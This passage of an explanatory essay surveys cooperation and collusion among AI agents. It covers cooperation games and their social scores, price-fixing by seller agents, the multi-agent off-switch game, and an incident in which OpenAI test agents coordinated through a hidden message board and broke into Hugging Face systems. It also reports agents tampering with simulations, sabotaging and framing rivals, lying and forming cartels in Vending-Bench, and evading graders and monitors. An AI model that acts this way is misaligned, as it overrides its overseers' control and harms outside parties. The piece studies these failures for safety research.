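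The extra scores raised the total reward earned by Gemini 3.1 Pro's programs from 1.79 to 2.75 per step. A low reward can mean that too few agents are cleaning or that too many are, and the extra scores show which. This is not evidence that selfish agents cooperate, however. *Discovering Cooperative Pipelines* (2026) points out that in the same set-up a single program controls all the agents, so it is solving one joint problem.

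Gallego saw no cheating in these runs, but when he prompted Claude Opus 4.6 to act as an attacker, it found five ways to tamper with the simulation. Some raised the reward up to 59-fold and also improved the social scores, so a designer relying on those scores to catch cheating would have missed it.

The scores can mislead even without tampering. In Cleanup, a simple program that walked each agent to the nearest apple and never cleaned scored 0.61 for equality, above the 0.54 of Gemini's best programs. But it earned only 0.10 per step, so its agents were equal mainly because they all had almost nothing. Sustainability is the average time at which agents collect rewards, so a group that ignored every apple until the last 100 of 1,000 steps would score about 950. A group that collected apples steadily would score only about 500, even though it would probably collect far more.

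Success rates also don't measure how much the agents gain. In the crowdfunding simulation, paid promises raised Claude Sonnet's launches from none in five runs to all five, but the participants' combined welfare fell slightly. In collective-risk games with identical partners, Grok's and Gemini's groups met the target every time, but Grok agents kept an average of 5 units while Gemini agents kept 20. A bonus for each target met would give agents no reason to stop contributing more than the target requires.

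### Tests in real markets and workplaces

All of these experiments are simulations, and most spell out the payoffs. Before relying on a mechanism, an operator should check that its agents respond to the incentive itself. If agents in the prisoner's dilemma cooperate just as readily under a contract whose payment is too small to deter defection, they are cooperating out of habit, and the habit might disappear with the next model or a reworded prompt. The test should use the instructions that owners actually write, since one sentence about the goal changed most models' behaviour in the collective-risk game.

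The operator should then let owners replace or retrain their agents for several months, and pay some owners to attack the rules. This would show whether selection still favours cooperation when new exploiters can enter. The operator should repeat the test with different starting shares of cooperative agents, including small ones, because a mechanism that works only when most agents already cooperate won't restore cooperation after it has broken down.

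A marketplace could also compare mechanisms by randomly assigning separate groups of traders to mediation, contracts or its existing rules, with real money at stake. It would need many groups, since one early defection may affect thousands of trades in the same market. The results should include the cost of running each mechanism, the deals agents abandoned and the effects on customers. Contracts might do well again if signing them took one step instead of several. If they still reduced trade, that would count against using them for small deals, even if nobody broke one.

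Workplaces are harder to test because the quality of work may not be apparent for months. The operator could reward agents according to the usual measures, such as tasks completed, and have people inspect a random sample of the work by standards that don't affect the reward. If a new rule improves the usual measures but not the inspection results, the agents have learned to satisfy the measures without doing better work. The inspections would have to continue after the trial, since agents that keep learning may not discover how to do this until later.

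## Do well-behaved agents make a well-behaved group?

Most of the skills that help agents serve a common goal also help them collude. Agents that can agree on a plan, divide the work and punish those that don't follow it can use those skills to finish a project, but also to overcharge customers or deceive their owners. This is a good reason to limit how freely agents cooperate. Making each agent honest and helpful towards its partners doesn't remove the risk, because members of a cartel also rely on each other to be honest and helpful. The group needs its own rules, and people have to decide the group's purpose.

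Anthropic had three to eight agents sell goods in a simulated market. All paid the same wholesale price, and each aimed to maximise its own profit. When the agents could message one another privately, they began colluding almost immediately, and by the third round they had explicitly agreed on minimum prices.

Repetition explains how such an agreement can last. Suppose $n$ sellers charge the same high price and share the profit equally. A seller that undercuts the others by a penny gets nearly all the profit once, but nothing afterwards if they respond with a price war. If another round follows with probability δ, keeping the price high is worthwhile when

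$$\frac{1}{n(1-\delta)} \ge 1, \quad \text{or} \quad \delta \ge 1 - \frac{1}{n}.$$

This is two-thirds for three sellers and seven-eighths for eight. The same threat sustains cooperation in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, so a designer who relies on repetition to keep trading partners honest also makes cartels more stable.

When Anthropic removed all direct communication, the agents still matched prices to the penny by reading a public listings board. Anthropic counts this as collusion too, but identical prices alone don't prove it, because sellers in a fully competitive market would also charge the same price, close to their cost. The test is how far above cost the price stays, which Anthropic doesn't report. If it stays high, banning private messages isn't enough to prevent collusion. Hiding sellers' prices from one another would make undercutting harder to detect, but it is difficult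 to do that and still show the prices to customers.

### Control and cooperation

*Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games* (Sourbut, Hammond and Wood, 2024) studies what happens when several people, called principals, each leave their decisions to an agent. Control is how well each agent serves its own principal, and cooperation is how well the agents do together. Both can fail through a lack of alignment or a lack of capability. Control can fail because an agent wants something its principal doesn't, or because it wants the right thing but is bad at getting it. Similarly, agents may fail to cooperate because their goals conflict, or because they coordinate badly even though their goals are compatible.

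In their example, two self-driving cars each choose between a motorway, worth 6 to a car, and a beach road, worth 2. If both choose the same road, congestion lowers its value to each car by 3 on the motorway or 2 on the beach road. Two pairs of passengers show why control and cooperation are both necessary. The first pair has the same preferences as the cars. The second pair are friends who want to stop for lunch together, so each gets 5 if the cars take the same road and 1 if they don't.

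| Roads taken | Cars' payoffs | Average for passengers who agree with the cars | Average for the friends |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Both on the motorway | 3, 3 | 3 | 5 |
| One on each road | 6, 2 | 4 | 1 |
| Both on the beach road | 0, 0 | 0 | 5 |

With the first pair, control is perfect but the cars don't cooperate. The motorway is the dominant choice because it gives a car 3 instead of 2 if the other car also takes it, and 6 instead of 0 if the other car doesn't. Both cars take it, so the passengers average 3, but they would average 4 if the cars took turns.

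Better cooperation among the cars harms the friends. If the cars learn to take turns on the motorway, their average rises from 3 to 4, but the friends never have lunch together and their average falls from 5 to 1.

Principals can lose almost everything even when they have perfect control over their agents. Suppose two agents play a prisoner's dilemma in which mutual cooperation gives each principal 99, mutual defection gives each 1, and a lone defector's principal gets 100 while the other gets 0. If each agent faithfully maximises its own principal's payoff, both will defect, and each principal will get 1 instead of 99. Sourbut and colleagues prove that the loss can come arbitrarily close to the whole range of possible payoffs, even in a game with only one equilibrium.

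They also prove that agents with very similar goals can fail almost as badly. In the traveler's dilemma, for example, two agents each name a whole-dollar price from $2 to $100. Their payoffs never differ by more than $4, so they want nearly the same outcomes. But if they have common knowledge of rationality, they end up with $2 each when they could have had $100 each.

Measuring alignment requires putting utilities on a common scale, because multiplying an agent's utility by ten or adding a constant doesn't change its preferences. In their experiments, Sourbut and colleagues subtract the average utility over all outcomes, then divide by the length of the resulting vector. If $\hat{u}$ is the principal's rescaled utility and $u$ is the agent's, their alignment is

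$$1 - \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert \hat{u} - u \rVert.$$

This is 1 for identical preferences and 0 for opposite ones. Between the friends and their cars, it is about 0.11.

An agent's individual capability is the share of the available gain it obtains, given what the others do. The group's collective capability is how far it gets from its worst equilibrium towards its highest total. Two rational cars have a collective capability of 0 if they both take the motorway every day and 1 if they always take different roads.

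Small individual mistakes can have large effects on the group. Suppose two agents each choose a level of care from 0 to 1,000, and each agent's payoff is its own level or one more than its partner's, whichever is lower. Perfectly rational agents both choose 1,000. But if both are at 9, an agent that raises its level alone gets only 10, so agents that are satisfied with 90% of the best payoff they could get by changing their own level will stay at 9. Sourbut and colleagues prove that for any error rate, however small, there is a game in which errors of that size can lose the group nearly all of the payoff it could have achieved.

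Perfect control and cooperation still don't guarantee the best total for the principals. In the original prisoner's dilemma, suppose one agent's program counts every point as 10. The agent's preferences stay the same, so it remains perfectly aligned with its owner. But a group that maximises the sum of the agents' utilities will now have this agent defect while its partner cooperates, because that counts as 30 and mutual cooperation counts as 22. The owners get a total of 3 instead of 4. The outcome is Pareto-optimal, but the sum gives one owner too much weight.

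An operator can't learn all this by watching a group work. In simulations with random games, Sourbut and colleagues found alignment much easier to estimate than capability, because judging capability requires knowing what the agents could have achieved. Their method also needs observations of the agents acting alone and together.

### When two agents bypass the human

Human authority over a group of agents depends on the agents letting people stop them, a property called corrigibility. Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues modelled it with an "off-switch game", in which an agent can act, wait for a human's approval or switch itself off. Suppose the action is equally likely to be worth 4 or −4, and the agent and the human share the payoff. Acting immediately is worth 0 on average, while waiting is worth 2 if the human approves only good actions. The agent's uncertainty therefore gives it a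 reason to wait.

The agent has less reason to wait for the human's decision if the human makes mistakes or the agent is confident. Suppose the agent's belief about the value of its action is a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and β measures how erratic the human's choices are. The agent is then willing to wait only if |μ| is at most σ²/2β.

*The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game* (Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond, 2026) shows that agents that would wait when alone may not wait when other agents are present. In its example, two countries' AI systems detect the same threat to undersea cables. The table shows one system's payoffs.

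| | Rival acts | Rival waits | Rival is off |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Act without approval | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Wait for approval | 2 | 6 | 5 |
| Switch off | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If its rival is off, a system gets 5 from waiting and 4 from acting, so each system is corrigible on its own. It is an equilibrium for both systems to wait, but also for both to act, because a system that waits while its rival acts gets 2 instead of the 3 it would get by acting. As in the stag hunt, the better choice depends on how much a system trusts its rival to wait. If it thinks its rival will wait with probability $p$, and otherwise act, it expects $2 + 4p$ from waiting and $3 + p$ from acting, so it should act if $p$ is below one-third.

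Agrawal and colleagues call a group corrigible only if it is an equilibrium for all the agents to wait and no equilibrium gives any agent a reason to bypass the human. This standard is demanding, and they chose the example's payoffs to illustrate the problem, so the example doesn't show how often real systems would fail.

The problem can occur even when the agents and the human all want the same thing. Suppose two maintenance agents can each change a setting. Either change alone is equally likely to be worth 4 or −4, but both together are worth 10. When asked, the human chooses the better option 90% of the time. An agent on its own should wait for approval, since waiting is worth 1.6 and acting is worth 0. But if the other agent will act anyway, acting is worth 10 and waiting is worth only 9, because the human might wrongly refuse. Both agents acting without approval is therefore an equilibrium.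 This does no harm if they are right that both changes together are worth 10, but if they are confidently wrong, they have skipped human approval when it matters most.

Agrawal and colleagues prove that two corrigible agents form a corrigible group if the effects of their actions simply add up, so that each action is worth the same amount whatever the other agent does. They call this result "knife-edge" and show several cases in which the group stops being corrigible when the effects interact.

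A designer can block the agents from acting without approval, rather than rely on their willingness to wait. This works only as long as the agents can't get around the block.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI tested its models' hacking skills on a set of problems called ExploitGym. OpenAI intended each agent to work in isolation, but some agents found a way to leave messages for one another. Many of them then broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

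Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), researchers from the AI safety organisations METR and Redwood Research, investigated what the agents had done. They report in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the intrusion. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, so most never used the message board.

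The agents on the board did much of what a designer would want from a team, but much of their common effort went into cheating the evaluation. They divided the work, asked for help and developed signals for holding back or vetoing an action. One agent assigned hundreds of tasks, and agents that received them often passed parts on to others. Some even risked failing their own tasks to run experiments that could help the group, although others sometimes pressured them to do so. By the standards of a public goods game, the agents were good contributors.

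OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the same kind of cooperation but gives no count of agents or messages. It also explains why agents sought help. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks agents discussed on the board were among those 198.

The two accounts differ somewhat on the motive. OpenAI emphasises agents' attempts to look up solutions, whereas Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents were mainly trying to find out how the scoring worked. These explanations are compatible, and OpenAI also describes agents reasoning about the scoring. Most already had an answer that would have passed, but they suspected it might fail an additional check, which OpenAI's version of the test didn't include. The intrusion therefore didn't improve their scores.

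Wijk and colleagues spent a total of six days at OpenAI, which provided the transcripts and could remove non-public information from their report. They took no payment, and say OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions except where the report notes it. They didn't investigate the earlier incidents in training or the company's planned remedies, so we have to rely on OpenAI's account of those.

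The incident is not a clear case of well-behaved agents forming a badly behaved group. In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, an analysis for the Cooperative AI Foundation, Anderson points out that agents were unlikely to find the message board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat. OpenAI had also run them with fewer safeguards than its public products have. It later found that ChatGPT's normal instructions and software could make a model over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure in this kind of test.

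Even so, the group seems to have made its members' behaviour worse. Of the 533 agents active on the board as the attack gathered pace, over 90% quickly joined in. Wijk and colleagues found that agents recognised the attack was unethical and outside their task, but wanted to help their peers. OpenAI describes one agent that hesitated because it lacked authorisation, then continued after another agent wrote "GO" and set a six-minute deadline.

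Some agents refused to take part. OpenAI's account describes agents that tried to stop the transfer of private data, although Anderson wrote on the same day that there was no evidence of any agent trying to report or stop the group. A designer could build on such resistance by giving agents an easy way to alert a human and rewarding them for using it.

Breaking up the group once did not stop it from forming again. Agents had been using an earlier message board since May. OpenAI cleared that board in early July when it rebuilt the affected system, without understanding the board's significance, and agents had created a new one by 8 July.

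Anderson predicts that groups of this kind will tend to have more ambitious goals than individual agents, because an agent with a difficult goal has more reason to seek help. The July agents looked for others mainly after getting stuck, as his reasoning suggests. But their goal was only to pass a test, so the incident gives his prediction limited support.

A monitor that checks agents one at a time can also miss the harmful purpose of their combined work. In an espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025, hackers divided the work into tasks that each looked harmless and gave them to separate Claude agents.

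Copies of a model also tend to fail together. Suppose an agent misbehaves on 1% of tasks, and its monitor misses 10% of misbehaviour. Misbehaviour goes unnoticed on 0.1% of tasks if the monitor's errors are independent of the agent's, but the figure could approach 1% if the two share the same blind spots. Anderson therefore recommends using a different model as the monitor, ideally from a different family.

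### When agents have incompatible tasks

Preventing agents from cooperating isn't a complete solution, because agents that don't cooperate may fight. In an Anthropic test, three agents that had to rewrite the same program in different languages quickly assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose. They sabotaged one another's work and sometimes framed a rival for it. Each was pursuing the task its user had set, so making the agents more determined to follow instructions would probably have worsened the conflict.

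Anthropic let each run continue for four hours. With two older models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, most runs either ended with one agent taking control by force or reached no settlement. In other runs, agents gave up, or realised that their instructions conflicted and agreed a truce. The lockouts by Mythos agents showed that more capable agents weren't always more peaceful.

A truce between agents may also fail their users. When agents settled their conflict with a performance contest, the losers abandoned the tasks their users had given them, so the agents' cooperation reduced the users' control. In many of the successful runs, the agents instead cleaned up the damage and asked a human to intervene, which let the users resolve the contradiction themselves.

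### How training can go wrong

Training agents to work together can cause different problems depending on what it rewards. Anderson distinguishes three approaches.

Fully cooperative training rewards agents for serving the group, which could make them too willing to adopt other agents' goals. Developers already train models to take instructions from a coordinating agent, and OpenAI believes that the unauthorised communication in July grew out of its multi-agent training. Such communication became more common during a training run that contributed to the main model involved. Attempts at complex cheating also increased during training, so learning to cooperate may have been only part of the cause. Anderson adds that limits on message length could encourage agents to communicate in ways that people can't easily read.

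Training can instead reward each agent for its own contribution, which gives agents a reason to look more useful than they are. Anderson expects some agents to claim credit deceptively or hide their work so that others can't use it.

The problem is worse if agents are rewarded for outperforming one another. Suppose each stag hunter's reward is its own payoff minus its partner's. If both hunt or both work alone, each gets 0. If only one hunts, it gets −1 and the other gets 1. Working alone is now better whatever the partner does, although under the original payoffs even a selfish agent would have hunted with a partner it trusted.

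Training agents to make money or defeat rivals may teach them to exploit others. Anderson cites Vending-Bench Arena, a simulation in which models run competing vending businesses. Claude lied, formed illegal cartels, threatened rivals and refused to pay refunds. Anthropic attributed this to training on business tasks and on resisting hostile agents. The behaviour disappeared when Anthropic left both out of the training for Opus 4.8.

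This is better evidence than a prediction, but it doesn't show which kind of training was responsible. Leaving out the training against hostile agents may also have made the model easier to exploit. Anderson also notes that an agent trained to resist outside influence may become less willing to let people correct it.

Adding an AI grader to penalise bad behaviour doesn't remove these incentives. If cheating still earns a high reward whenever the grader misses it, training favours agents that cheat more subtly. Several agents might learn to deceive the grader together.

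### Institutions for AI agents

If no training method prevents all these failures, the designer also has to regulate how the agents interact. In *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI*, Törnberg (2026) proposes seven principles, drawing on research into how people manage shared resources, run organisations and produce reliable knowledge. He illustrates them with scientific journals whose authors, reviewers and editors are AI agents. The last column of the table lists the difficulties he acknowledges or leaves open.

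| Principle | Example for a journal | Difficulty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Contribute in return for benefits | Operators earn the right to submit papers by reviewing others | Superficial reviews, collusion and barriers to newcomers |
| Make authority accountable | Editors must perform well, and authors can appeal | Conformity, and more power for established editors |
| Separate different functions | Decide whether a finding is sound separately from whether it is important | Coordination may suffer |
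| Keep judgements independent | Reviewers from different operators and model families give their views before conferring | It is unclear when sharing information helps and when it spreads errors |
| Reward criticism and correction | Papers stay open to challenge, and replications earn credit | Pointless or strategic challenges |
| Keep people in charge of goals | People set research priorities, and agents choose the methods | Agents may pursue measurable progress and neglect unexpected discoveries |
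| Learn and adapt | Compare rules in experiments and revise them | Rules that work alone may fail in combination |

The reviewing rule addresses a public goods problem. If every paper needs three reviews, an operator has to provide three for each paper it submits. But its agents could write thousands of empty reviews, and two operators could agree to approve each other's papers. Törnberg suggests having agents review the reviews, which might help, but they could neglect that job too.

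Sanctions are also harder to apply to agents than to people. An agent with a bad reputation can be replaced by a fresh copy, so Törnberg would hold the person or organisation that operates it responsible. He would also record which model made each contribution, so that an editor could tell whether three favourable reviews came from copies of the same model.

Public records make such checks easier, but Törnberg acknowledges that they can also help agents coordinate without permission. The sellers that matched prices through a public listings board may have done this. More openness may not always be safer, so a designer has to decide who needs each piece of information.

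Törnberg would give people authority over the group's goals and the risks it may take, and make them answerable to anyone their decisions affect. They wouldn't have to approve every action. But in July, agents with assigned tasks adopted a different goal, so assigning authority isn't enough. Someone also has to notice when the goal changes and be able to stop the work.

Törnberg has no experimental results for these principles yet. He runs MoltJournal, a journal for AI agents that applies five of the principles, and discloses this as a competing interest.

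### What would settle the question

Törnberg proposes comparing populations of agents that have the same models, tasks and resources but follow different rules. Researchers would have to count groups rather than individual agents. A thousand agents that share a message board amount to one observation, because one agent's idea can change what all the others do.

Ruling out rare failures would require testing many groups. If 1% of groups fail, 300 independent groups still have about a 5% chance of all behaving well. A few successful demonstrations are therefore weak evidence that a safeguard prevents uncommon disasters.

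The most informative experiment would vary the safeguards on individual agents separately from the rules for the group, and would also test the same agents alone. If group rules help only when individual safeguards are weak, developers could concentrate on improving the agents. If the rules also prevent failures among agents that behave well alone, the group needs safeguards of its own.

The tests should include impossible tasks, conflicting instructions and unofficial ways to communicate, since these conditions have already led to problems. They should also include agents that try to recruit others to a harmful goal. Training should continue under the new rules, because agents may learn to evade them.

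Researchers would need to measure separately how much useful work the group does, whether it keeps to its assigned goals and how it affects outsiders. A ban on all communication might prevent collusion but also make the group useless. In a market test, higher profits could mean that the sellers have become more efficient or that they are overcharging, so researchers would also have to check how customers fared.

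Investigating real incidents could help identify the causes of misbehaviour. According to the technology news site The Decoder, METR wants independent investigators to establish whether particular training runs caused the misbehaviour and whether the developer's planned remedies would address the causes. METR acknowledges that a full investigation could take weeks or months.

OpenAI says its current system for monitoring agents' written reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the Hugging Face breach. But OpenAI made this assessment after the breach, when it knew what to look for, and it had used that knowledge to improve the monitors in its investigation. A fairer test would use incidents the monitors' designers had never seen, involving groups of agents that communicate in unfamiliar ways.
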